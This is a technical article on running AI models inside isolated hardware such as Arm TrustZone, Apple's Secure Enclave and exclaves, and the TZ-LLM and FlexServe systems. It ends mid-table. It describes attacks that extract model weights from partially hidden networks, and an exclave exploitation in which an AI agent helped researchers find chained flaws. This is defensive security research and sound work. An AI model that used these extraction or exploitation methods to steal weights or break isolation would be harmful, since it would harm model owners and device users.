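Films and models both lose value with age, so protection that lasts a limited time can be enough. A developer who replaces a model every six months might reasonably accept that someone will extract the old one after a year. But if the new model is only a light revision of the old one, the stolen weights would still be worth almost as much as the current ones.

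## Small networks already run in isolation, from face matching to ambient sensing

The protected video path isolates a decoder from Android, and phones already give some neural networks similar protection. iPhones have matched faces this way since 2017. In November 2026 Apple described a newer system that recognises faces and voices in the home. These systems show that isolated inference is practical on a consumer device. But Apple designed them to protect the user's data, so they are weaker evidence that isolation can protect a model from the device's owner.

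### From the camera to the match

Apple describes how Face ID, its face-unlocking system, recognises someone:

1. When the owner raises or taps the phone, or an app asks for Face ID, the camera looks for a face. Face ID normally also checks that the person's eyes are open and directed at the phone.
2. The camera projects thousands of infrared dots to build a depth map, and takes a flat infrared image as well. It randomises the order of the captures and projects a pattern specific to that phone, which makes a recording or a mask harder to pass off as a face.
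3. The phone digitally signs the images and depth maps and sends them to the Secure Enclave.
4. The Secure Neural Engine, a protected form of Apple's NPU, turns them into a mathematical representation of the face and compares it with the one stored when the owner enrolled.
5. The Secure Enclave unlocks the phone, or reports a valid match to the app or payment that asked for one.

Another network, which Apple trained to spot photos and masks, guards against spoofing.

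The signature lets the Secure Enclave reject images that did not come from the phone's own camera, but it does not keep images secret. Apple calls the link between sensor and Secure Enclave secure but explains the encryption only for Touch ID, its fingerprint reader. Each built-in fingerprint sensor and its Secure Enclave receive a shared random key at the factory, which they use to establish a session key. The main processor forwards the scan but cannot read it.

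The Secure Enclave encrypts the enrolled face data and stores it for its own use only. Apple says this data never leaves the device, even in a backup. An app that uses Face ID receives only a pass or fail result.

### How Face ID shares the neural engine

Apple runs the Secure Enclave's own processor at a low clock speed to help protect it against clock and power attacks, so that processor can't run a neural network quickly. Apple has given the Secure Enclave a neural engine in two different ways.

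| | A11 to A13 chips | A14, M1 and later chips |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the Secure Neural Engine | Inside the Secure Enclave | A secure mode of the main processor's neural engine |
| Limit on the memory it can reach | A memory-management unit, similar to Arm's SMMU, under the Secure Enclave's control | A dedicated engine that encrypts and authenticates memory, with its own key and memory range |
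| Switching between ordinary and secure work | Apple describes none | A hardware controller resets the engine's state at every switch |

The older arrangement is easier to reason about, but the newer one lets apps use the same circuits when nobody is unlocking the phone, which is presumably why Apple changed it.

The reset is meant to keep an app's next job on the shared engine from picking up traces of a face left there. Apple does not specify which registers, buffers and caches "state" covers, so outsiders have to trust that the reset is thorough.

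The newer chips also encrypt the Secure Enclave's memory with two temporary keys, one for its private data and one for data it shares with the neural engine. The engine can therefore process face data without using the key that protects the private data.

The same kind of switch could protect a model's weights, since a reset would also clear any weights left in the engine. Face matching is an easy case because it takes only a moment, and other apps can then use the engine again. A language model needs the engine for as long as it is generating text, which makes sharing with other apps much harder.

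### Android's rule for strong biometrics

Google requires isolation on Android too. Its Compatibility Definition Document, the rulebook for device makers, sorts fingerprint and face readers into three classes. Only Class 3, the strongest, can unlock keys in Android Keystore.

Class 2 and 3 biometric readers must do their matching outside Android's apps and kernel, either in a TEE or on a separate chip with a secure channel to a TEE. The rulebook also requires encryption and authentication of any data that could identify the user, and a camera-based system must keep its frames unreadable to Android during enrolment and matching. Class 1 readers are exempt from the isolation rule, so a phone with face unlock does not necessarily match faces in isolation.

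The rules don't require a neural network, so a fingerprint reader can meet them with older matching methods. They protect the images and templates but don't require the maker to keep the matching software secret.

### Apple's Secure Exclaves

Face ID runs briefly, but a device that listens for a voice or watches for a familiar face has to run continuously. Apple calls this ambient sensing. Its HomeView, a home device with a camera and microphone, recognises up to six people by face and voice. *Secure Exclaves and Ambient Sensing* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's rule that such sensing must not make recordings or give the main operating system access to what the sensors pick up.

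Apple runs small networks in Secure Exclaves, which are isolated programs on the main processor. MacRumors' *Apple Explains How HomeView Keeps Camera Data Private* (2026) reports that exclaves can use the full application processor. This makes them faster than the Secure Enclave, but they lose the side-channel protection of a separate processor because they share cores with the main operating system.

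*Apple details Secure Exclaves, isolated runtimes for camera and microphone data* (Pogorelec, 2026) is the most detailed press account of exclaves. Exclaves have their own operating system, built on a version of the small L4 kernel that Apple also uses in the Secure Enclave. To use a resource, a program in this system needs a "capability", a handle that identifies the resource and authorises access to it.

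The Secure Page Table Monitor keeps the main kernel out of the exclaves' memory. Page tables record which physical memory each program can reach, and a kernel normally controls them. On Apple chips from the A15 and M2 onwards, the monitor runs at a higher privilege level than the kernel and protects the tables from it. An attacker who takes over the main kernel would therefore also have to break the monitor to give the kernel access to an exclave's memory.

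Independent researchers describe much the same structure. Steffin and Classen analysed the monitor and exclaves in *Modern iOS Security Features* (2025), a year before Apple's post. *Beyond XNU* (2026), a talk at the Recon security conference, places both in a "guarded world", a secure mode that Apple designed for its own chips. The main kernel communicates with exclaves through defined interfaces, using messages and shared memory.

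What passes through those interfaces depends on the mode:

- In ambient mode, the exclave sends out only simple facts, such as that it heard a certain sound or recognised an enrolled person. It discards the raw audio and video after processing. Apple audits each interface to check that it gives out only the information the feature needs.
- In active mode, the main operating system can receive the full camera or microphone data. A controller releases the data only after confirming that an indicator is on and has been visible for long enough. On HomeView the controller operates the light directly. On an iPhone, another exclave checks that the indicator's pixels are bright enough and that nearby pixels don't obscure them.

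When HomeView starts, its person-recognition exclave loads "enrolled face and voice models" and a database of identities from a separate storage exclave. These "models" are probably stored likenesses of household members, not the weights of the recognition network.

Apple also uses exclaves for the Siri Recap and Live Rewind features, and says they strengthen "Hey Siri" detection. On the iPhone 18 Pro, Apple added another source of image data to Face ID's face matching, according to Jadhav (2026) in *Apple adds supplemental image processing to iPhone 18 Pro Face ID*. AppleInsider's *Supplemental image data used in Face ID authentication on iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) reports that the addition involves a secure exclave and may make unlocking faster.

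### Do exclaves use the neural engine?

Exclaves can very probably run on the neural engine as well as the ordinary cores. The Eclectic Light Company's article on M4 chips said that they do. MacRumors' phrase "full application processor" also supports this, because Apple's security guide describes the neural engine as part of the Application Processor.

It is less clear how an exclave's job on the engine stays separate from an app's. The reset Apple describes for Face ID happens when the engine switches between the Application Processor's tasks and the Secure Enclave's. An exclave runs on the Application Processor, so a switch from an exclave to an app might not trigger that reset. Apple may well have built another safeguard, since it says isolation features across many parts of the chip protect exclaves. Anyone copying the design to protect a secret model would need to know what that safeguard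 is.

### Breaking into exclaves

News of a successful attack on exclaves appeared less than two weeks after Apple's post. *Exclave Exploitation and the Camera Indicator Lights* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the summary of security researcher Stefan Esser's forthcoming talk at Black Hat Asia. Esser's team began with a single flaw in one exclave service, which gave them a foothold on older devices. An AI agent in the team's research environment then found more flaws, until the team could run its own code in exclaves on the newest devices. By combining the flaws, the team could move from one exclave to the next.

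The team targeted the indicator lights, which are meant to show that a camera or microphone is fully active. The summary promises an explanation of what it takes to tamper with them, but does not say that the team switched one off while recording. The passage Tsai quotes does not mention any theft of face data, voice data or model weights, or any break of the Secure Enclave.

Running code inside an exclave is still a serious compromise. An exclave has to read its own data, so an attacker who controls the person-recognition exclave could presumably read whatever it has loaded, including its network. An attacker who can move between exclaves also weakens the protection gained by separating them. The kernel underneath is an even more valuable target, and researchers are already testing it. Antid0te's *Is the Secure Kernel really secure?* describes simulating a malicious exclave that attacks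 this kernel.

The AI agent's role should worry anyone who relies on attacks being difficult. Finding flaws in closed, unfamiliar software used to take a few specialists a lot of time. If an agent can do much of the searching, models that were not valuable enough to justify that effort may become worth stealing.

### Why these networks are easier to isolate

Apple and Android phone makers have deployed isolated inference under conditions that most model developers don't have.

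These networks are small and do one job. An iPhone reserves a region of memory for the Secure Enclave at startup, much as Android phones reserve memory for the secure world. Apps can't use that memory even when nobody is unlocking the phone, so the maker has a strong reason to keep the region small. A face matcher's memory needs are predictable because it does the same calculation every time, whereas a language model's needs grow with the length of the conversation.

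Apple designs the chip, writes the isolated operating system and supplies the neural network for Face ID. So it can adapt the neural engine to Face ID, run code in the Secure Enclave without another company's permission, and release a key without proving the phone's state to an outside model provider. A developer who sells a model for other companies' phones has to solve all of these problems through contracts, attestation or both.

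These small networks produce tiny outputs. A face match is one bit, yes or no. Naming one of six people, or nobody, takes log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. Each token from a language model with a 128,000-token vocabulary can carry up to about 17 bits, so a 300-token answer can carry up to about 5,100 bits.

Small outputs make the boundary much easier to check. An auditor can confirm that an interface carries only a name, but can't easily confirm that a paragraph of text contains nothing secret. Small outputs also slow leaks. If a flaw let HomeView's recognition code hide a 1 MB photograph in its answers, the code would need nearly three million recognitions to send the whole photograph at 2.8 bits per answer.

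A face matcher's small output also makes it harder to imitate. Face ID accepts signed images from its own camera and returns only yes or no, which leaves very little data for training a copy.

### Protecting people's data is not protecting weights

Apple promises to protect the faces, voices and recordings that Face ID and HomeView handle, but it doesn't promise to keep the networks secret. Agyemang and colleagues found that Apple leaves the weights of many of its other models readable in its operating systems. Isolation may hide a face-matching network's weights while the network runs, but only as a by-product of protecting personal data.

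The lack of a well-known theft of these weights is only weak evidence that the hardware would stop one. Few people have a reason to steal Face ID's network, which is useful mainly with Apple's camera and Secure Enclave. A leading language model would run on any suitable computer, and far more effort would go into stealing it.

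## Checking whether a model fits in the secure world

Apple can set aside enough memory for Face ID's small network every time an iPhone starts. A language model is hundreds of times larger than the memory most phones reserve for the secure world, and also needs far more computing power. A developer can estimate a model's memory and computing needs with a little arithmetic before writing any code.

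### Counting the bytes

The memory for a model's weights is

bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Llama-3-8B has about eight billion weights, so it needs about 8 GB at 8 bits per weight and 4 GB at 4 bits. Real files are slightly larger, probably because most formats store a scaling factor for each small group of weights. Wang and colleagues measured 8,137 MB (about 8.5 billion bytes) for the 8-bit version in their TZ-LLM tests.

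The model also needs working memory. With a 512-token prompt, Llama-3-8B used another 266.5 MB for intermediate results and about 140 MB for the inference program and its tables. The key-value cache, which stores what the model has computed about earlier tokens, took 64 MB. That is 1 MB for every eight tokens, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens would need about 1 GB for the cache.

The secure world typically has 10–32 MB, compared with the total of about 8.4 GB. OP-TEE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a 32 MB setup that leaves 30 MB for trusted applications. *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (2022) puts the limit even lower, at 3–5 MB. The table compares some models with OP-TEE's 30 MB. DeiT-small is an image classifier with about 22 million weights.

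| Model | Bits per weight | Memory for weights | Compared with 30 MB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 8 GB | 267 times too large |
| Llama-3-8B | 4 | 4 GB | 133 times too large |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 4 | 550 MB | 18 times too large |
| DeiT-small | 32 | 88 MB | 3 times too large |
| DeiT-small | 8 | 22 MB | Fits, with 8 MB for everything else |

Compression can bring a small image classifier within the limit, but not Llama-3-8B, which would take up 1 GB even at one bit per weight.

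### Estimating the speed

Because a language model normally reads all its weights for each token, the memory sets an upper limit on its speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

A 64-bit connection to LPDDR4X, a common type of phone memory, delivers at most about 34 GB per second. At that speed, an 8.5 GB model can generate at most four tokens per second. Halving the bits per weight doubles the limit. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, so they run faster than their size suggests, but they still need memory for all their weights.

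The limit is the same in both worlds because they share memory chips. A faster processor doesn't raise it either. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B generated text only 1.3 times faster on their test board's NPU than on its CPU.

The NPU helps much more with the prompt, which it processed 12.5 times faster. A model can process many prompt tokens together, reading each weight once and using it many times, so the number of calculations limits its speed. Each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so 512 tokens and eight billion weights require about 8.2 trillion operations. This work accounts for much of the time to first token, the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first output.

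A model too large for the secure world could be loaded one piece at a time, but the device would have to load the whole model again for every token. Reading Llama-3-8B from storage took 4.05 seconds on TZ-LLM's board, so a 300-token answer would take at least 20 minutes. Keeping the encrypted weights in ordinary memory would avoid the reads, but the device would still have to decrypt the weights for each token, which took 0.89 seconds. The model would generate little more than one token per second at best, and it would still occupy 8 GB of the phone's memory.

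### Why the secure world gets so little memory

TrustZone's secure memory is a few contiguous regions that device makers usually fix at boot, so apps can't use it even when the secure world is idle. *ShadowNet* (2020), a design that splits a model between the secure and normal worlds, gives this as the reason OP-TEE usually reserves so little memory.

Reserving enough memory for a large language model would leave most phones with too little for everything else. Wu and colleagues found that a OnePlus 12 with 16 GB of memory used 8.83 GB immediately after starting, with no apps open. Setting aside 8.4 GB for Llama-3-8B would leave 7.6 GB, less than the phone was already using.

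Whoever builds the firmware can allot more secure memory. For example, a patch from the Apache Software Foundation for an emulated Arm board raises it from 15 MB to 31 MB by changing constants in the firmware and OP-TEE. The developer then has to rebuild both.

Storing gigabytes rather than megabytes in the secure world requires a setup that few people have tried. In *What are the maximal heap size and stack size for Trusted Applications*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user wanted to keep 1.3 GB of confidential data in the secure world of a Jetson board. The first reply was that this might not be a use "we have considered and tested". DaneLLL (2022) later pointed to the setting for the size of the secure memory, which was 16 MB in the example.

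The alternative is to borrow memory from Android only when the model runs. Linux's Contiguous Memory Allocator supports this by reserving a range of addresses at boot but letting apps use the memory there as long as their data can be moved. When the secure world needs the block, Linux has to copy each occupied page elsewhere, update the tables that record its location, and release the old page. On a busy phone, Linux may have to copy gigabytes of data.

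### What a simple design costs

TZ-LLM and FlexServe both test a deliberately simple design that borrows memory in this way and runs the model on the CPU. Both teams used boards with a Rockchip RK3588 chip, 16 GB of memory and an NPU rated at six trillion operations per second.

In TZ-LLM's test, the simple design took 11.6 seconds to prepare Llama-3-8B before it could start on the prompt:

| Step | Time |
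|---|---|
| Start the inference program | 0.06 seconds |
| Read the model's description | 0.45 seconds |
| Set up the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | 1.80 seconds |
| Allocate secure memory | 4.35 seconds |
| Read the weights from storage | 4.05 seconds |
| Decrypt the weights | 0.89 seconds |

Nearly all the allocation time, 4.18 seconds, was spent on the block for the weights. This is close to the worst case because Wang and colleagues filled much of the memory with other data that Linux had to move. Decryption was a small part of the total because the trusted application decrypted the weights in bulk.

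The CPU then took 164.6 seconds to process a 512-token prompt, so the user would wait almost three minutes for the first token. Preparation would account for less than 7% of that wait. Using the NPU would cut processing to about 13 seconds, and preparation would then be nearly half of the wait, so both steps need to be faster. Preparation would take up an even larger share of the wait for a short prompt.

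FlexServe's measurements are similar. With 8 GB of memory already in use, allocating another 8 GB as one contiguous block took 6.44 seconds. An ordinary allocation took 0.56 seconds because Linux could use free pages anywhere in memory. Reading 8 GB from storage took 3.27 seconds, and decrypting it on four processor cores took 1.32 seconds.

Wu and colleagues also processed a 128-token prompt, which took 30.06 seconds on the CPU in the secure world and 1.94 seconds on the NPU in the normal world. Elsewhere in the paper they give the NPU's time for a prompt of this size as 2.83 seconds, which would still make it more than ten times faster. The CPU needed 0.23 seconds per prompt token in this test and 0.32 seconds in TZ-LLM's test.

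This agreement is limited evidence, because both teams work at the same institute in Shanghai, share some members and tested the same chip. Each team also built its simple design as a baseline for a faster one. A recent phone may have a faster processor than these boards, and its storage may be faster or slower than their solid-state drives. The memory calculation doesn't depend on any of this, so developers can rely on it more than on the timings.

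TZ-LLM and FlexServe reduce these delays by doing several preparation steps at once and letting the secure world use the NPU.

### Running a whole model on the CPU

Researchers began with models small enough to avoid most of these problems. *Confidential Deep Learning* (2019) describes using OP-TEE to run proprietary models on the CPUs of devices that the model's owner doesn't trust.

*Towards Characterizing and Limiting Information Exposure in DNN Layers* (2019) tested OP-TEE on a Raspberry Pi 3 with 16 MB of secure memory. Most networks were too large to fit all their layers in that space, so the researchers protected only the last layers of a small image classifier while they fine-tuned it. *Confidential Deep Learning* notes that this board lacks the controller that separates secure memory from normal memory. Tests on the board can measure the overhead of running a model in OP-TEE, but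 they don't show that the memory is protected.

OP-TEE's design also makes large models awkward to run. A trusted application can't start several threads, so it can't spread its calculations over the processor's cores without changes to the system. OP-TEE also doesn't support C++ libraries, and inference programs such as llama.cpp are written in C++.

In *TEE-X*, Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) changed the model to suit the secure world. They ran whole vision transformers, a type of image model, inside OP-TEE on a Jetson AGX Xavier board. Their method replaces each large table of weights with two thinner ones. For a layer with n inputs and m outputs, this reduces the number of weights from n × m to h × (n + m), where the developer chooses h. A smaller h saves more memory and time but may make the model less accurate.

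Wilson and colleagues set h from the speed they need:

h = (n × m ÷ (n + m)) × (GPU time per operation ÷ TEE time per operation)

For a layer with 384 inputs and 1,536 outputs, the first part is about 307. If each operation takes four times as long in the TEE as on the GPU, h is about 77, and the layer shrinks from 590,000 weights to 148,000. It then needs a quarter of the calculations, which makes up for the slower processor.

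Some layers are more sensitive to lost detail than others. To find them, the team added random noise to one layer at a time and measured the drop in the model's accuracy. They gave a larger h to layers where noise caused a larger drop. They then trained the replacement tables to imitate the original model. They also used processor instructions that handle four numbers at once.

In some setups, TEE-X was as fast as the board's GPU when classifying one image at a time. The GPU would be faster with several images, because it can process them in parallel. The method suits a camera that needs quick answers about single frames, if the developer can retrain the model. It helps much less with a large language model, since a quarter of Llama-3-8B would still be 2 GB.

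### Keeping only some layers inside

Another approach is to put the most sensitive part of the model in the secure world and run the rest on a GPU or NPU in the normal world. This saves memory and most of the computing time. Its security depends on the exposed weights being of little use to a thief, but experiments suggest they are very useful.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested five such designs, each of which hides a different part of the model:

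- DarkneTZ hides the last layer.
- Serdab hides the first four layers.
- Magnitude hides the 1% of weights with the largest values.
- SOTER hides a random 20% of the layers and rescales the others.
- ShadowNet hides the simple steps between the large layers, and disguises the weights of the large layers before running them outside.

The attacker in these tests could download public models and query the protected model, but the number of queries had to be less than 1% of the number of examples in its training data. The attacker built a copy from the exposed weights and a similar public model, then trained the copy on the protected model's outputs.

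These copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies made when the whole model was hidden. With no protection, the ratio was 4.24. Hiding part of the model therefore removed only about 10% to 15% of the advantage an attacker gets from seeing the whole model.

Training spreads private information through the whole network, so there may be no small part that contains all of it. Hiding more layers helps, but the right number varied so much between models and datasets that a developer would have to test each case. Such tests take a lot of resources, and a better attack could overturn the result.

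Disguising the exposed weights has also failed. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on language models protected by five disguises. A company often makes a private model by fine-tuning a public one, which changes the weights only slightly. A group of weights can be treated as an arrow, and the disguised arrow still points in nearly the same direction as the public one. Matching the arrows recovered the private weights with over 98% accuracy. The paper also proposes a stronger disguise that changes the directions, but it has been tested against attacks for much less time than ordinary encryption.

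This kind of attack requires a public model related to the private one. A company that trained its model from scratch may be safer from this attack, but it also has more to lose by leaving weights in the normal world.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues propose TEESlice, which separates the public and private parts of a model before training. It runs an unchanged public model outside the secure world and trains small private additions that stay inside. In their tests, this protected the private weights about as well as hiding the whole model, with no loss of accuracy and less than a tenth of the computation of the other partial designs. TEESlice is a sensible choice for developers who only need to protect what they added to a public model, but it doesn't help when the whole model is secret.

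### Who may install a trusted application

Even if a model fits, loading it into a phone's secure world requires permission from the chip maker or device maker. Researchers can avoid needing permission by using development boards whose firmware they control. In FlexServe's design for real devices, the device vendor must sign the trusted application with its private key.

The app developer needs more than a signature from the phone maker. According to OP-TEE, ordinary Android apps can't reach the TEE's driver by default, so the maker has to change the system's access rules. The maker may also have to enlarge the secure memory and rebuild the firmware. A developer who wants to support several brands has to negotiate these changes with each of them.

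An inference program would also add to a trusted computing base (TCB) that is already large. *Memory-Efficient and Secure DNN Inference on TrustZone-enabled Consumer IoT Devices* (2024) counts 192,114 lines of code in TrustZone's trusted firmware and 242,849 in the secure operating system, not including any trusted applications.

Even the film industry's trusted applications are hard to obtain. According to OP-TEE, Linaro has reference versions for Widevine and PlayReady but shares them only with members that have signed agreements with Google and Microsoft. A company that builds its own cameras or robots has it easier because it can sign the firmware and choose the size of the secure memory itself.

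## Giving TrustZone code the use of the graphics and neural processors

A model that fits in secure memory still runs slowly if it can use only the CPU. Giving it access to the NPU or the graphics processor (GPU) is difficult because these accelerators read memory without going through the CPU, and software in the normal world controls them.

### Why an accelerator is hard to lend

A driver, the part of the kernel that operates a device, writes each job's instructions and data into memory and starts the job through the accelerator's control registers. The accelerator fetches them by DMA and sends the CPU an interrupt when it has finished. Many accelerators also have their own page tables, which the driver fills in. An attacker who controls the driver therefore controls the registers and any page tables, and can make the accelerator copy any memory it is allowed to reach to a place Android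 can read. This includes the secure world's model weights if the NPU can read them.

Moving the driver into the secure world would take that control away from Android, but it would bring in a lot of code. *GPUReplay* (Park and Lin, 2021) counts 45,000 lines in the driver for Arm's Mali GPUs. The library that translates apps' requests into GPU instructions adds 48 MB of machine code. Much of this software is proprietary, and it needs a full operating system to run. Security databases listed 46 vulnerabilities in GPU software in 2020 alone. NPU drivers are also large. Wang and colleagues estimate that the one for their Rockchip board, with the parts of Linux it depends on, has over 60,000 lines.

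Phones also need their accelerators for other work. The GPU draws the screen, and ordinary apps use the NPU to recognise objects and text. The secure and normal worlds could each have their own driver and take turns, but moving the Rockchip NPU from one driver to the other takes 32 milliseconds, mostly because the new driver has to set up the power and clock again. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so if the secure world gave the NPU back after every layer for a camera app to use, switching back and forth would add about two seconds to each token.

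### Early designs for sharing a GPU

The simplest solution is to give the accelerator to the secure world permanently. *SecDeep* (Liu, Garcia and colleagues, 2021) assigns the GPU to the secure world at boot. Only code that handles the user's data runs in the secure world, while the code that sets up each layer stays in the normal world and works with encrypted stand-ins of the same size. On seven image networks, SecDeep was 16 to 172 times faster than unaccelerated CPU code, which is a weak baseline. It was only about as fast as an unprotected CPU using its vector instructions, and three to five times slower than an unprotected GPU. The team also had to simulate the secure access to the GPU because Arm's driver was not fully open.

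SecDeep protects the user's photographs but leaves the model's weights readable in the normal world. Permanently assigning the GPU to the secure world might suit a camera without a screen, but a phone's normal world needs the GPU to draw the display.

Park and Lin found a way to leave the driver out. Most neural networks run the same GPU jobs in the same order whatever the input, so a developer can record the driver's work once and reuse it:

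1. The developer runs the network on a trusted machine with the full GPU software. About 700 extra lines in the driver log every register access and save the memory that holds the GPU's instructions.
2. The developer ships the recording to the device. For AlexNet it covers 45 jobs and 8,542 register accesses, and compresses to 0.2 MB.
3. A small program in the secure world takes over the GPU, loads the recorded instructions, inserts the new input and repeats the register accesses.
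4. It reads the result and gives the GPU back.

The secure-world program has about 1,000 lines of code. On a Mali GPU, replay was 20% faster on average than the full software because it skips much of the CPU's work.

A recording generally works only on the GPU model that produced it. Park and Lin patched recordings from two smaller Mali GPUs to run on a larger one, but phones at the time used around 80 GPU models. *Safe and Practical GPU Acceleration in TrustZone* (Park and Lin, 2021) avoids the need to own them all by running the driver on a cloud server, which operates the GPU in the customer's phone over the internet. The server never needs the weights or the user's input. Sending each register access separately took several hundred seconds, but grouping the accesses and predicting their results cut this to between 10 and 40 seconds.

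Replay suits an image classifier better than a language model. A recording fixes the size of every job, but a conversation grows with each token, so a developer would probably need to make many recordings or pad conversations to a few standard lengths. Replay also uses as much GPU memory as an ordinary run, so the secure world would still need gigabytes of memory for a language model's weights.

*StrongBox* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) leaves the full GPU driver in the normal world but prevents it from reading the decrypted data. (This system is unrelated to Android StrongBox.) The driver allocates memory, loads encrypted data and schedules the job. A small program in the secure monitor at EL3 then blocks Android's access to the GPU's registers, makes sure no other job is running, checks the GPU's page tables, decrypts the data and starts the job. When the GPU finishes, the program encrypts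 the results before restoring Android's access.

Two barriers protect the decrypted data. The StrongBox GPU system hides individual pages of memory from Android with a stage-2 page table, which hypervisors use to limit what a kernel can reach. TrustZone's address space controller stops other devices from reading the same memory by DMA.

This protection increased the running time of six general benchmarks by 4.70% to 15.26%, and of three image networks by 2.80% to 19.67%. The network tests kept the inputs and outputs secret but only checked the weights for tampering, so they do not measure how much time decrypting a secret model would add. The prototype reserves a fixed 264 MB of memory, far too little for a large language model.

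The trusted program has fewer than 1,800 lines of code. Deng and colleagues list SecDeep's GPU driver as part of its secure world. Including the driver would add about 30,000 lines to the roughly 1,000 that Liu and colleagues count. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, warns that the StrongBox GPU system is still vulnerable to known attacks on TrustZone.

### TZ-LLM loads the model while it runs

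TZ-LLM addresses slow model loading as well as NPU access. A language model uses its weights in a fixed order, so TZ-LLM loads them in that order and starts processing the prompt as soon as the first ones are ready. While the NPU computes one layer, the CPU can decrypt the weights for the next, and the storage can read those for a later one.

If the steps overlap perfectly, the longest of three totals sets the wait:

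time to first token ≥ max(reading, CPU work, computation)

Here, CPU work means allocating memory, decrypting weights and doing the CPU's share of the model's calculations, while computation means all the calculations on the CPU and NPU. For Llama-3-8B with a 512-token prompt, preparing the weights takes about 9 seconds and computation with the NPU takes about 13. Overlapping the two steps perfectly could therefore cut the wait from 22 seconds to little more than 13. In tests with a fifth of the weights already in memory, TZ-LLM's times were at most 10.4% above the minimum possible with perfect overlap.

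To get this close, TZ-LLM gives the model's own calculations priority on the CPU. When none are ready, the CPU prepares whichever weights the model needs soonest. TZ-LLM also divides allocation and decryption into small pieces, so the CPU can pause this work when a calculation becomes ready. This shortened the wait by up to another 16.2%.

TrustZone requires the protected weights to stay in one contiguous block, so TZ-LLM extends the block from one end. Linux frees the memory next to the block, and the encrypted weights are loaded from storage directly into that memory before it is protected. The secure world then checks that the new memory adjoins the block, protects it and decrypts the weights in place.

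After answering a prompt, TZ-LLM keeps the decrypted weights until Android needs the memory, then releases them from the end of the block, starting with the last layers. It can start the next prompt immediately on the early layers that remain while the later ones load. Caching more weights shortens the wait only until the rest can load entirely during computation.

### Two drivers for one NPU

TZ-LLM leaves the full NPU driver in the normal world, where it manages the power, the clock speed and the queue of jobs. A second driver of about 1,000 lines in the secure world prepares and starts the model's jobs. For each of them, the normal driver puts an empty placeholder in its queue. When the placeholder's turn comes, the secure driver takes over:

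1. It blocks Android's access to the NPU's registers and directs the NPU's interrupts to the secure world.
2. It waits for any ordinary job to finish.
3. It gives the NPU access to the model's memory and starts the secure job.
4. When the job ends, it removes that access and returns the NPU to Android.

The order of these steps matters. If the NPU could read the weights before step 2, an ordinary job that was still running could copy them. If Android could still reach the registers during step 2, it could start another job. Android still controls the queue, so the secure driver numbers its jobs and rejects any that Android repeats or sends out of order.

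The secure driver runs without kernel privileges and can access only the NPU and the memory for its jobs, so a flaw in it should not expose other trusted applications, such as the one that stores payment keys.

Wang and colleagues tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights on chats, summaries and phone-control tasks. Compared with the simple design that loads everything first and runs on the CPU, TZ-LLM cut the time to first token by 76.1% to 90.9%. The wait was still 5.2% to 28.3% longer than for an unprotected model that also loaded its weights from storage. After the first token, TZ-LLM generated text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly than the unprotected model.

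A developer who didn't need protection could also keep the whole model in memory permanently. Compared with this faster option, TZ-LLM's overhead was 8.1% to 21.2% on the summaries and phone-control tasks, but 2.5 to 3.7 times on the chats, whose prompts are too short to hide the loading time. Caching would reduce this overhead. Models that use only part of their weights for each token benefit less from TZ-LLM because it still loads all the weights.

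### FlexServe lets Android manage memory it cannot read

TZ-LLM hides the delay of assembling one large block of memory, whereas FlexServe doesn't need such a block. FlexServe's monitor uses a stage-2 page table to make individual pages inaccessible to Android, as the StrongBox GPU system does. The pages can be anywhere in memory, so allocating 8 GB took 0.57 seconds, about as long as an ordinary allocation. The monitor also removes the pages from the SMMU's tables to keep other devices from reading them by DMA.

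Android can still reclaim this memory when it runs short, and FlexServe selects which pages to release. Weights take the least work to release, because the device has an encrypted copy in storage and FlexServe only needs to wipe them. It has to encrypt and save a conversation's key-value cache before wiping it. FlexServe returns control to Android immediately and wipes the pages in the background. An app that tries to use a page before it has been wiped has to wait. Together, these methods cut the time to reclaim 128 MB from 74.69 milliseconds to 2.89.

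FlexServe protects the NPU in much the same way. For a secure job, the monitor hides the NPU's registers from Android and lets the NPU reach only protected pages, so it can't copy weights into ordinary memory. FlexServe reuses Android's own driver instead of adding a second one. The monitor puts the driver in a sandbox that the rest of Android cannot reach, and the switch takes 0.21 milliseconds.

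The sandbox stops Android from tampering with the driver during a secure job, but Android controls the same driver between jobs. Wu and colleagues argue that the driver's leftover data can't affect a secure job, because starting one does not depend on earlier jobs. Their argument doesn't cover the driver's code, which a compromised kernel could have altered beforehand. A company adopting the design should have the monitor check that code at every switch.

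Stage-2 page tables slow ordinary apps a little, because the processor must consult a second set of tables when it looks up an address. FlexServe turns them off when nobody has used the model for a while. This exposes the part of the monitor that runs at EL2, so another part at EL3 first stores a hash of it in secure memory. At the next request, the EL3 part turns the tables back on and checks the hash, which takes about 3 milliseconds.

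Wang and colleagues considered stage-2 tables for TZ-LLM but noted that the system has to wipe all the protected memory before turning the tables off. Keeping the weights in memory for the next prompt therefore means leaving them on, which slows the phone's apps.

### What FlexServe's speedups measure

Wu and colleagues report that FlexServe reached the first token 10.05 times faster on average than the simple CPU design. It was 2.44 times faster than an improved version that overlaps the loading steps and uses the NPU but still needs a contiguous block. These averages cover very different tests. The 10.05 is the mean of the three results in the middle column below:

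| Test | Speedup over the simple design | Speedup over the improved design |
|---|---|---|
| One model, nothing cached | 7.15 times | 1.85 times |
| Groups of models with a 4 GB cache | 8.84 times | Up to 2.53 times |
| Agent tasks that call several models in turn | 14.15 times | 2.94 times |

The top row is the most relevant for a developer who ships one model and expects people to open it occasionally. FlexServe's advantage over the improved design also depends on how full the memory is. The two were about equally fast when no other programs were using memory, but FlexServe became up to 3.05 times faster as the background load rose towards 10 GB.

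Ordinary programs kept 97.2% of their normal performance in tests that alternated between them and the model. Fixed rules for managing the memory did worse. Permanently reserving 8 GB for the secure world cut a database's throughput from 1,546 to 883 transactions per second. Releasing the memory after every answer avoided that loss, but the model then took about 2.5 times as long to produce its first token.

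### Choosing between TZ-LLM and FlexServe

| | TZ-LLM | FlexServe |
|---|---|---|
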